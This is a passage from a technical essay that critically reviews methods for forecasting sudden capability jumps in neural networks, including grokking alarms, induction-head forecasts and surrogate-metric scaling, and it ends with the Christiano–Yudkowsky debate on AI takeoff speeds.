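Their curvature measurements fit another explanation at least as well. The lowest curvature stayed near zero for most of training and became negative during the largest disturbances, so the loss curved downward in at least one direction at those moments. The disturbances may also be overshoots from steps that are too long, as in the catapult effect, which requires no barrier.

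### When the order of two gradient steps matters

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal called the commutator defect. Take two batches of training examples, A and B. From the current parameters, take a gradient step on A and then one on B, and call the result θ_AB. Then return to the starting point and take the steps in the opposite order to get θ_BA. The defect is

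$$D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where η is the step size (0.001), g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and the double bars mean length. Suppose a network has one parameter and the slope of the loss is 1 on both batches. On A the slope is the same everywhere, while on B it changes by 50 for each unit the parameter moves. A step on A moves the parameter by 0.001 and lowers the slope on B to 0.95, so the two steps together cover 0.00195. In the opposite order they cover 0.002. The difference is 0.00005, and dividing it by 0.001 × 0.001 gives a defect of 50.

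Xu's alarm goes off when the defect is above both 20 and 10 times its early value. Xu tested it on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions, and in Dyck it counts the open brackets at each point in a string. The alarm came before grokking in all 11 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs that Xu counted. In the slowest SCAN run, it went off at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000. One other SCAN network grokked at step 2,500 without setting off the alarm.

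The length of the warning depends heavily on the test accuracy that counts as grokking. Xu normally counted a model as having grokked once its test accuracy had stayed at 98% or more for three checks in a row. For one learning rate on each task, Xu also recorded when accuracy first reached 95%. By that measure, the average warning shrinks from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN.

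The alarm is a poor guide to the timing of the jump. Xu fitted the SCAN results with

$$\text{lead time}=0.149\,t^{1.18}$$

where t is the step at which the network groks. A forecaster doesn't know t, so the formula is useful only if the alarm step, t minus the lead time, reveals it. According to the formula, the alarm step rises with t to a maximum of about 2,400, when t is about 15,600, and then falls again. An alarm at step 2,000 could therefore mean grokking at about step 8,100 or about step 24,400. Above about 39,000 steps, the lead time is longer than the whole run. For the network that took 115,000 steps, the formula gives a warning of about 140,000 steps, so the alarm would have had to go off before training began. The individual runs show the same problem. Two networks with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at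 step 16,000.

The formula nevertheless has an R² of 0.990, mostly because every alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. The lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm step, so in long runs it is close to the grokking time itself. If the alarm always went off at step 1,000, whatever the network was doing, the lead time would be 1,000 steps for a network that grokked at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that grokked at step 100,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17. Xu regards an exponent above 1 as a common property of grokking, but an alarm at a fixed step would also produce one.

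Xu's companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, includes a better test of false alarms. Networks trained on six operations modulo 97 grokked four and never grokked the other two. On the two they never grokked, the defect still rose to 30–50 times its early value, well above the tenfold threshold. On the other four it rose at least 513-fold, but Xu acknowledges that this difference separates the groups only in retrospect, because their curves overlap early in training. Networks without weight decay showed similar growth and did not generalise. The later paper reports no false positives among six control networks, but this means only that none of them grokked, not that none triggered the alarm.

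Part of the rise may reflect memorisation. The numerator of the defect shrinks in proportion to the gradients and the denominator in proportion to their square, so if the gradients become ten times smaller and the curvature stays the same, the defect becomes ten times larger. Gradients shrink whenever a network fits its training data, whether or not it later generalises, though the curvature often falls too.

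Xu also intervened in training. On modular arithmetic, pushing the parameters in the direction of the defect did not make grokking happen earlier in any of 27 runs. Xu then restricted each gradient step to the few directions that an ordinary run mostly follows. Removing 75% of the movement in other directions delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking. Partially restricting training to randomly chosen directions had little effect. Grokking evidently depends on movement in particular directions, but these results don't show that it requires a large defect.

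On SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports that pushes raising the defect made grokking 32–50% faster, except for one large push that stopped a SCAN network from grokking. These effects are hard to distinguish from chance. A Dyck network grokked at about step 1,500 after a push and at about step 4,500 when Xu suppressed the defect, but three ordinary networks with the same learning rate took 2,900 to 7,500 steps. On SCAN, the network that grokked faster after a push took about 8,500 steps, while three ordinary networks in the main experiment with the same learning rate took 6,500 to 7,200.

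### Runs that do not grok

A good test of false alarms needs networks that closely resemble grokking ones but never generalise. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simple way to produce them. Since a + b equals b + a, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer. When researchers split an addition table at random into equal training and test halves, about half of the test entries have their mirror image in the training set. Tian and colleagues instead kept each entry and its mirror image in the same half. With everything else unchanged, test accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 epochs in ten runs with different seeds and splits.

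Two signs that other researchers had linked to grokking still appeared. The training loss had sudden spikes, which Vimal Thilak and colleagues had reported in 2022 nearly always accompany grokking. Some frequencies also stood out in the network's weights, as they do when a network learns the circle method that Nanda and colleagues described, though much more weakly than in a grokked network. A forecast based on either sign alone could therefore have wrongly predicted grokking. Tian and colleagues did not calculate Notsawo's 400-step measure or Xu's defect on this split, and both would be worth testing there.

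The networks trained on the mirrored split might still grok with much longer training or with weight decay, which Tian and colleagues did not use. The mirrored split gives the network half of the distinct sums, counting a + b and b + a as one, while an ordinary half-and-half split gives it about three quarters. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked with weight decay after training on a random 30% of the table, which covers only about 51% of the distinct sums. Notsawo and colleagues appear to have treated a + b and b + a as one example, which would also have kept mirror images together, and many of their networks generalised. Grokking was still absent when only 70% of the mirrored pairs stayed together, but it returned at 60%.

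*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tested an alarm for grokking on new runs, using 5 networks that grokked and 12 that did not, and counted both misses and false alarms. The method tracks the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers for 100 training examples, and fits a simple linear model to how those probabilities change over short stretches of training. The alarm goes off when the linear model's error rises far above its usual level for that run.

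| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error passes 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error passes 10 times its usual level, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error passes 20 times its usual level | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule, which the researchers had chosen in advance, produced ten alarms, six of them false. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and flagged none of the networks that grokked. The signal ranked grokking runs above the others fairly well, but no threshold in the table would make a dependable alarm.

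### Measuring how much room there is around a solution

A network's surroundings in the landscape can also change during training. Hoogland and colleagues track them with the local learning coefficient, which measures how many nearby parameter settings are almost as good as the current one. Around a minimum, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the coefficient. With a single parameter w and a loss of w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range 100-fold and the second tenfold.

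A low coefficient means that the parameters can change in many ways without raising the loss much. Researchers estimate it by moving the parameters at random near their current values and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

The theory behind this measure, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives one reason to expect sudden changes. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible solutions against the data. Given n examples, such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

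$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n$$

where ℓ is the loss per example. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 20 higher. The simple solution wins until there are about 19,800 examples, and then the complex one takes over. But the formula shows only which solution the data favour. It doesn't show how gradient descent gets from one to the other, or whether there is a barrier on the way.

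Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, then the two parts of the circuit that continues repeated patterns, and finally it stabilized. They found similar stages with other random seeds. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that these plateaus can reveal stages that are not visible in the training loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also reports brief plateaus between periods of change in small transformers that learn to fit lines to data.

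So far, researchers have used the coefficient to describe training afterwards. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its curve, looked for flat points to mark the boundaries between stages, and then matched the stages to changes in the model. The coefficient rises in some stages and falls in others, so neither a rise nor a fall is a simple warning sign. Changing the data used to estimate the coefficient can also move a boundary by about 1,000 steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

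### Should a network slow down before it escapes?

Ecologists have long tried to predict sudden collapses in lakes and fisheries. Their best-known warning sign is critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. If disturbances die away at rate k, steady random shocks make the system's state fluctuate with variance proportional to 1/k. When k falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between one day's state and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

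Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, would not expect a system to slow down before chance pushes it out of a state that is still stable. They explain that slowing down works best as a warning when gradual environmental change is destroying the stable state itself. Laboratory experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria have shown this. In the trap that Ersoy and Wiesner built, the data and the weight penalty stayed fixed throughout the wait, so the basin kept its shape. The absence of slowing down would therefore not rule out a barrier.

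Real transitions can involve both a gradual change in the system and a chance escape. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes basins that become narrower and steeper, which makes a chance escape more likely while variance and correlation fall. An ecologist looking for slowing down would mistake this for growing stability. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that slowing down may also appear only very close to the tipping point. By then, noise may already have pushed the system out of its basin. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) therefore recommends measuring recovery and the likelihood of escape separately.

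Slowing down can also happen without a barrier. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple model that lingers on a plateau near an almost stable solution because the loss is nearly flat in some directions. Memorisation alone may also slow changes in a network's parameters, whether or not the network later groks. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) develops a different warning sign for departures from saddles.

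*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) claims to find a pattern like critical slowing down before grokking. It tracks a measure of how evenly a network's internal variation is spread across components, and finds that the time left until grokking is proportional to (H − H*)^1.65, where H is the measure and H* is its value at the threshold. But this formula implies that the measure speeds up as it approaches the threshold. When it is halfway there, only 32% of the time remains, so the second half of the distance takes less than half as long as the first. The formula was fitted only to networks that grokked, and it explains 54% of the variation in the time left. The average warning of about 12,000 steps is counted from when the forecast's error first drops below 20%, which nobody could know until the network had grokked.

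A more direct test would be to copy a network at several points on its plateau, nudge the parameters of each copy and time its recovery. If later copies take longer to recover, the network's current solution is becoming less stable. If the recovery time stays the same and the jumps still come at random, noise-driven escape is the more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues nudged their grokking networks in a similar way, but measured how far the networks strayed over a short period rather than how long they took to recover. They found that a nudge had about three times as much effect when their alarm signal was high.

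### A forecast that passed blind tests

The most successful forecasts so far concern induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed on an artificial language. In each model, Howe measured the formation of an earlier head that the induction head relies on, which links each token to the one before it. When the earlier head's score reached 0.10, Howe predicted that the model would become able to continue patterns about 975 training steps later.

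The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Intervals 300 steps wide, calibrated on half of the runs, contained the actual time in all 15 of the others. A threshold on the training loss was just as good at ranking the runs by when the ability appeared, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump had already begun. Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new networks. It was right for 10 of 10 networks with a wider design and 9 of 10 with a different language. It gave no false alarms on networks that could not acquire the ability because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer.

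This is also evidence against a memoryless wait in these networks. If each jump had depended on a rare random fluctuation, no signal 975 steps earlier could have predicted it to within about 150 steps. The useful part of the circuit was forming before the whole circuit worked.

Howe then tried to break the rule with a language in which linking each token to the previous one was useful in itself. The earlier head now formed even in networks that could never continue patterns, setting off the alarm in all 10. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight simultaneous improvement in the model's ability to continue patterns. Halving the learning rate also broke the original rule, by more than doubling the 975-step gap. Across 80 runs, the jump came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies a jump at about step 5,950. Howe tested a range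 based on this ratio on five new networks with another learning rate, and the jump fell within it in all five.

Grokking was harder to forecast. Howe's forecaster warned of it a median of 10,400 steps ahead in networks learning handwritten digits. But in a set of runs on arithmetic-like tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms down to 5%, because networks that had learned much of the right structure but could not generalise showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to generalise.

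The induction forecast also depended on knowing in advance which component to watch, and for most abilities nobody knows which one that is. A laboratory that trains its largest model only once has no repeat runs to calibrate a forecast interval. It also lacks matching runs in which the ability cannot appear, which it would need to count false alarms.

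## Tests of forecasts made from surrogate metrics

A laboratory can forecast a large model's score by testing small models and extending the trend. But on many tasks the small models all score near zero or near chance, so there is no trend to extend. Researchers therefore use a surrogate metric that starts to change at smaller model sizes, such as the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. They fit a curve to the small models' surrogate values, extend it to the large model, and convert the predicted value back into a score.

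People use surrogate metrics for three tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The easiest is ranking two ways of training a model. It is harder to predict how high a score will go once it has started to rise. The third task, which is needed to warn of a jump, is predicting an ability that no available model shows, and researchers have tested this far less than the other two.

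### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the trend

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find which steps in computing a score make it hard to predict. They started with the probability that a model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and the smoother Brier score did not restore it.

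The probability a model gives to the right answer is easy to extrapolate to larger models but hard to convert back into a multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets 0.5 and the other two get 0.05 each, it answers incorrectly, even though the right answer still has a probability of 0.4. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, and the errors do not cancel out over a whole benchmark.

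### Ranking ways of training a model

A laboratory that only wants to know which of two datasets to train on can skip the conversion. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) tested how well small models predict the better dataset. The researchers trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They treated the largest models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks as the correct ranking of the datasets, then measured how many of the 300 pairs they could order correctly using only smaller models. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

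Ranking datasets with 150-million-parameter models gave the right order for about 80% of pairs of datasets, using roughly 2% of the computation. When the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, much smaller models ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly on some benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the computation. Eight methods that fitted curves across several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at a single size.

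The exceptions were two mathematics benchmarks, where the researchers' rankings stayed close to chance whichever surrogate they used. The rankings became more than 80% correct only when the researchers also judged the large models by the probability they assigned to the right answer. The small models therefore predicted the large models' surrogate results well, but not their scores.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark's answers often differ from the text a small model has trained on. Their method, rBridge, instead measures how well the small model predicts each token of a worked solution written by a leading model. It gives more weight to tokens the leading model was confident about, on the theory that they carry the reasoning rather than the formatting. With models of under 100 million parameters, rBridge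 ranked 80.8% of the DataDecide pairs correctly on two benchmarks and needed at least 100 times less computation than the other measures compared.

Patel and colleagues also run an expert's solution through the model, but calculate 80 measures from it. Each measure combines one of ten statistics, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely, with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens. A person can write the solution because the method needs only the text, whereas rBridge also needs the leading model's probabilities. Their best measure ranked more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly at about 0.001% of the computation. Ranking by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computation to match that accuracy.

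In a harder test, they ranked 18 finished models from six families on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. They used four of the benchmarks to decide how to combine the 80 measures, and the other two to test the ranking. The rank correlation with the true scores averaged 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. Part of that gap exists because the other two methods used no benchmark scores.

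Even a perfect ranking gives no warning of a jump, because it doesn't show whether either model will be able to do the task.

### Forecasting a score that has begun to rise

A score of zero may only mean that the success rate is too low for the test to detect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt each question until they succeeded, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated success rate of 0.005%. The researchers expected the success rate to follow

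$$P\approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that depend on the task. This has the same form as the earlier formula for answers in which every token must be right, so small models can lie on the curve even when an ordinary test gives them a score of zero.

Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to predict the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion parameters. They also used the loss on the right answer for questions that the small models hardly ever solved.

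| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, after training on code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Programming, after training on code and other text | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction was wrong by only 0.05% of the actual rate, but the last was wrong by 19%. The extrapolation was also short, since the larger model needed only about 2.6 times as much computation as the largest one used for the fit.

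rBridge can bridge a larger gap in size. Koh and colleagues calculated it for a model with 1 billion parameters and related it to the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion that had trained on the same amount of the same text. They repeatedly fitted a curve to four fifths of the points and predicted the rest. Across six benchmarks, the average error was 1.4 percentage points for the 13-billion model and 1.5 for the 32-billion one. Most of the gain over simpler measures came from using a leading model's solutions, and the token weights added little. But the fit used the large models' own scores at other points in training, so the test mainly shows that the method can fill gaps in a curve.

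A more demanding test took curves from one training dataset and applied them to another, predicting a 7-billion-parameter model's scores from those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Four of the five predictions were within 1.5 points of the actual scores, and the fifth was 9.7 points too high.

Patel and colleagues forecast much further ahead within a single training run. They used copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved during the first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The error averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computation alone. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exactly right. Because the test covered one training run and one final score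 per benchmark, some of the near-perfect predictions are probably luck. On harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the surrogate but did not use it to forecast accuracy.

Forecasts of this kind often fail, because most tasks do not scale predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* bases that finding on 46 tasks from an earlier study, of which only 18 showed accuracy following a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. (Pretraining is a language model's main training, on a large body of general text.)

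The pattern can also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. On CoQA, which of two training datasets was better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or code. On a third task, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments might therefore make more than 18 of the 46 tasks predictable.

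### Forecasting an ability that no available model shows

The tasks that matter for predicting jumps are those on which accuracy rises suddenly. On these tasks, the curve that describes small models' scores stops applying at some larger model size, and that size can't be determined from the small models' scores.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a break in the relationship between pretraining loss and performance on some benchmarks. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, regardless of their size or amount of training. On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems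 in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, then gradually improved.

Smoother scoring did not remove this threshold on the two exams. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get by giving all four options the same probability.

If a laboratory knew the threshold, it could predict how large a model it needed, because loss falls predictably with size. But comparing losses reveals the threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such abilities just by extending the trend from models with higher loss. Their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites later work in which loss still corresponded to ability across model sizes, designs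 and ways of splitting text, as long as the training data stayed the same.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate the threshold before any model had crossed it. Finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task, lets a weaker model rise above chance on that task. The more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. The researchers finetuned copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, on varying numbers of examples. They then described the threshold with the formula

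$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

where E is the loss at which models begin to beat chance, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants.

Suppose α is 1, and the threshold is a loss of 2.00 with 4,096 examples, 1.95 with 1,024 and 1.90 with 256. The threshold falls by 0.05 each time the number of examples falls to a quarter. It would be 1.75 with the four examples that an ordinary prompt might contain.

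Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the true thresholds. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the most-trained copies to see how early they could make a successful forecast. On MMLU, they succeeded with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the factor was 3.9, although one forecast between two successful ones failed. On the other two benchmarks, the factors were 2.3 and 1.9. They note that OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-4 from models with 1,000 times less computation, but only for abilities that were already improving.

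An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. In a final experiment, the researchers used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model almost never solved. They predicted that success would begin at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of roughly three, though the factor would be lower for smaller models, whose loss falls faster as they grow. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because there is no larger LLaMA 2 model.

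Larger models were also already succeeding on the four benchmarks. To find out how often the method predicts an ability that never appears, researchers would need to test it on tasks that the larger models fail, much as Howe tested for false alarms with networks that could not acquire the ability.

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues took another approach in 2024, using benchmark scores from many public models to place the models on a common scale of capability. This approach can use existing models, but Patel and colleagues point out that such methods need scores well above zero from a broad range of models, and a new ability may have none.

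Hu and colleagues' method of repeated attempts also ran into limits on eight further tasks, in which models had to continue deliberately unnatural patterns. On five, success rose faster than their formula allows, and they could fit the curves only after seeing the results. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task and rely on a better one as it grows. If so, the small models' curve describes a mechanism that the large model no longer relies on. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. They may still have been capable, since a model with a one-in-a-million chance on a question would fail every attempt about 90% of the time.

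### Surrogates and barriers

All these methods need some measure related to the ability to improve before the ability appears, and at a barrier none does. The probability of the right answer, the fit to an expert's solution and the success rate over 100,000 attempts would all fluctuate around the same values until the network crossed the barrier. Pretraining loss could keep falling as the network learned other things, but this would not help predict when the network would cross. A forecaster could not tell whether the network would acquire the ability later or never.

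A surrogate that rises steadily during a training run is therefore evidence against a barrier. The threshold that Du and colleagues found is also evidence against one, though less direct. Their models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to improve at about the same loss. If the models had gained these abilities by crossing a barrier at random, the timing would have depended on luck and the number of training steps as well as the loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one long run at each size, with a copy of the model saved about every 43 billion tokens.

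Finetuning might work even when there is a barrier in the pretraining loss, because it uses the loss on a single task instead, which may not have that barrier. A large gain from a few hundred examples would suggest that a better solution was close by, but would not indicate when, or whether, ordinary training would reach it. Snell and colleagues do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability that is already there.

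A laboratory could also count how many of its small training runs cross the barrier, much as Hu and colleagues counted successful attempts. If the mean wait is a million steps, 500 runs of 10,000 steps each should produce about five crossings, enough to estimate the mean roughly. Extending that estimate to a larger network would be risky, because the wait grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier height to noise. If the mean wait is a million steps and the prefactor is one step, a 10% error in the ratio makes the predicted wait about four times too long or too short.

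## From jumps in single abilities to jumps in AI as a whole

Even if every useful AI skill lay behind its own barrier and appeared suddenly, progress in AI as a whole could still be smooth, unless many of the skills depended on the same advance.

### Ten thousand independent skills

Imagine 10,000 skills, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any given month, regardless of what happens to the others. A single skill takes a little over eight years on average, and the time already spent waiting is no help in dating it. But about 100 skills appear in the first month, with a standard deviation of

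$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 10$$

so the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. Over the first year, about 1,136 skills appear, give or take 32. If there were only 100 skills in all, progress would be much bumpier. About 37% of months would bring no new skill at first, and 8% would bring three or more.

Real skills differ in importance, and the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows for this. In the model, a network's knowledge is a collection of separate skills, each either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently needed ones first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the loss that remains to be removed after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss. The next skill removes about α/n of that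 loss, which is 0.5% for a network with 100 skills and 0.005% for one with 10,000, so the steps soon become too small to see. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on a mixture of sparse parity tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

The loss weights a skill by how often the training text requires it, which may have little to do with how much people value it. A rarely needed skill barely affects the loss, but it could be what makes a model useful to a chemist. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that usefulness rises smoothly.

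### What makes the total uneven

The sum above assumes that skills appear independently. Suppose instead that the 10,000 skills fall into 100 groups of 100, and that all the skills in a group appear when one missing prerequisite arrives, which has a 1% chance of happening each month. On average, 100 skills still appear in the first month, but the standard deviation is now about 100 instead of 10. There is a 37% chance that no skills appear and an 8% chance that at least 300 do. This happens even though the correlation between two skills picked at random is only about 0.01.

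A single skill that many others require can have a larger effect. Suppose half of the 10,000 skills require it. If the other requirements for those 5,000 skills are already met, all 5,000 appear in the month AI gains it, 50 times the usual monthly number. If work on them can begin only then, the monthly number roughly doubles, so the total grows faster but doesn't jump.

AI Impacts considers a related argument about uneven skills. A machine that replaces a person at a task has to be good enough at every part of it, so by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. For instance, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to allow on the road, they may be much better than people at noticing cyclists, and cyclists' safety might improve suddenly. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation,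 but accepts that this doesn't work for every strength. For example, a driver who still has to steer can't benefit from a computer's speed.

Progress can also look uneven because it comes from a few large training runs. If a laboratory releases one model a year, users see nothing new for eleven months and then get about 1,136 skills at once. This isn't a discontinuity if earlier models also came once a year, because each release brings the total back to its trend. To cause a discontinuity, a run would have to be much larger than the trend in spending implied. Christiano, an AI researcher who generally expects gradual progress, granted in 2021 that he would expect more abrupt change if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

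Software is also easy to copy. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it's hard to see how it could create one. The first system with human-level abilities could soon be running on many machines, but so could a new audio player, as AI Impacts points out, and each copy of the player only replaces a slightly worse player that was already there.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

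General intelligence might be a gate of this kind. This possibility is central to a long dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects powerful AI to arrive abruptly. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that someone will build a slightly worse AI first, and that it will already have transformed the world by the time the better one arrives. He made this measurable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that summarises the dispute. The essay also reports that Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning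 a sudden rise to very powerful AI.

In the 2021 discussions, Christiano extended the argument to new methods that start out worse than the old ones but improve faster. Such a method can produce a huge gain if people adopt it late, but he expected them to adopt it while it was still slightly worse. To illustrate how much the timing matters, an old method might score 100 and improve by 5% a year, while a new one scores 10 and doubles every year.

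| Year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 116 | 80 |
| 4 | 122 | 160 |
| 7 | 141 | 1,280 |

If people switch when the two methods are level, after about three and a half years, the best available score starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. If nobody uses the new method until year 7, the score jumps from 141 to 1,280, which is about 45 years of progress at the old rate. In both cases the new method is worse than the old one for several years, but the best available score never falls because the old method is still available.

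Christiano expects an early switch in any field that attracts a lot of money, since many people are watching for promising methods and have already taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky replies that the decisive work often happens outside the areas that get the most money. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while far more money was going into other ways to travel. Christiano's prediction also depends on how broadly the field is defined, since few people were working on powered aeroplanes but many were working on flight if balloons and airships are included.

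Yudkowsky also replies that a curve may look smooth only once someone knows what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a machine whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. Its IQ is about 8 after four years and about 24 after five, and hardly anyone notices. Between the sixth year and the seventh it goes from 73 to 219, and everything changes. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a smooth curve drawn afterwards as proof that people could have seen the change coming. It helps less with forecasting, because almost any history fits some hidden smooth curve.

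Yudkowsky's other main argument concerns feedback. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If it is 0.999, a batch of 1,000 neutrons dwindles to almost nothing over 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the batch grows to about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks that AI which improves AI could cross a similar threshold after a small change in design. Christiano replies that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He expects the mediocre AI to take over from human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If AI capability had been doubling once a year, the next doubling would then take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into a single year, so even Christiano's gradual version could end very quickly. Neither version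 needs a valley, because every step is an improvement.

A further argument for jumps is that human invention is a discrete search. Inventors can combine components they already understand, change several at once on paper, and build only the result. They don't need useful intermediate versions, and there may not be any, since a locomotive missing a vital valve doesn't run. These long steps make a field less likely to get stuck at a valley, but they also let it reach much higher performance when it crosses one. In practice, though, inventors often sell cruder versions along the way. Early steam engines were too weak and wasteful to pull a train, but mine owners still paid for them to pump water.

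### Humans and chimpanzees

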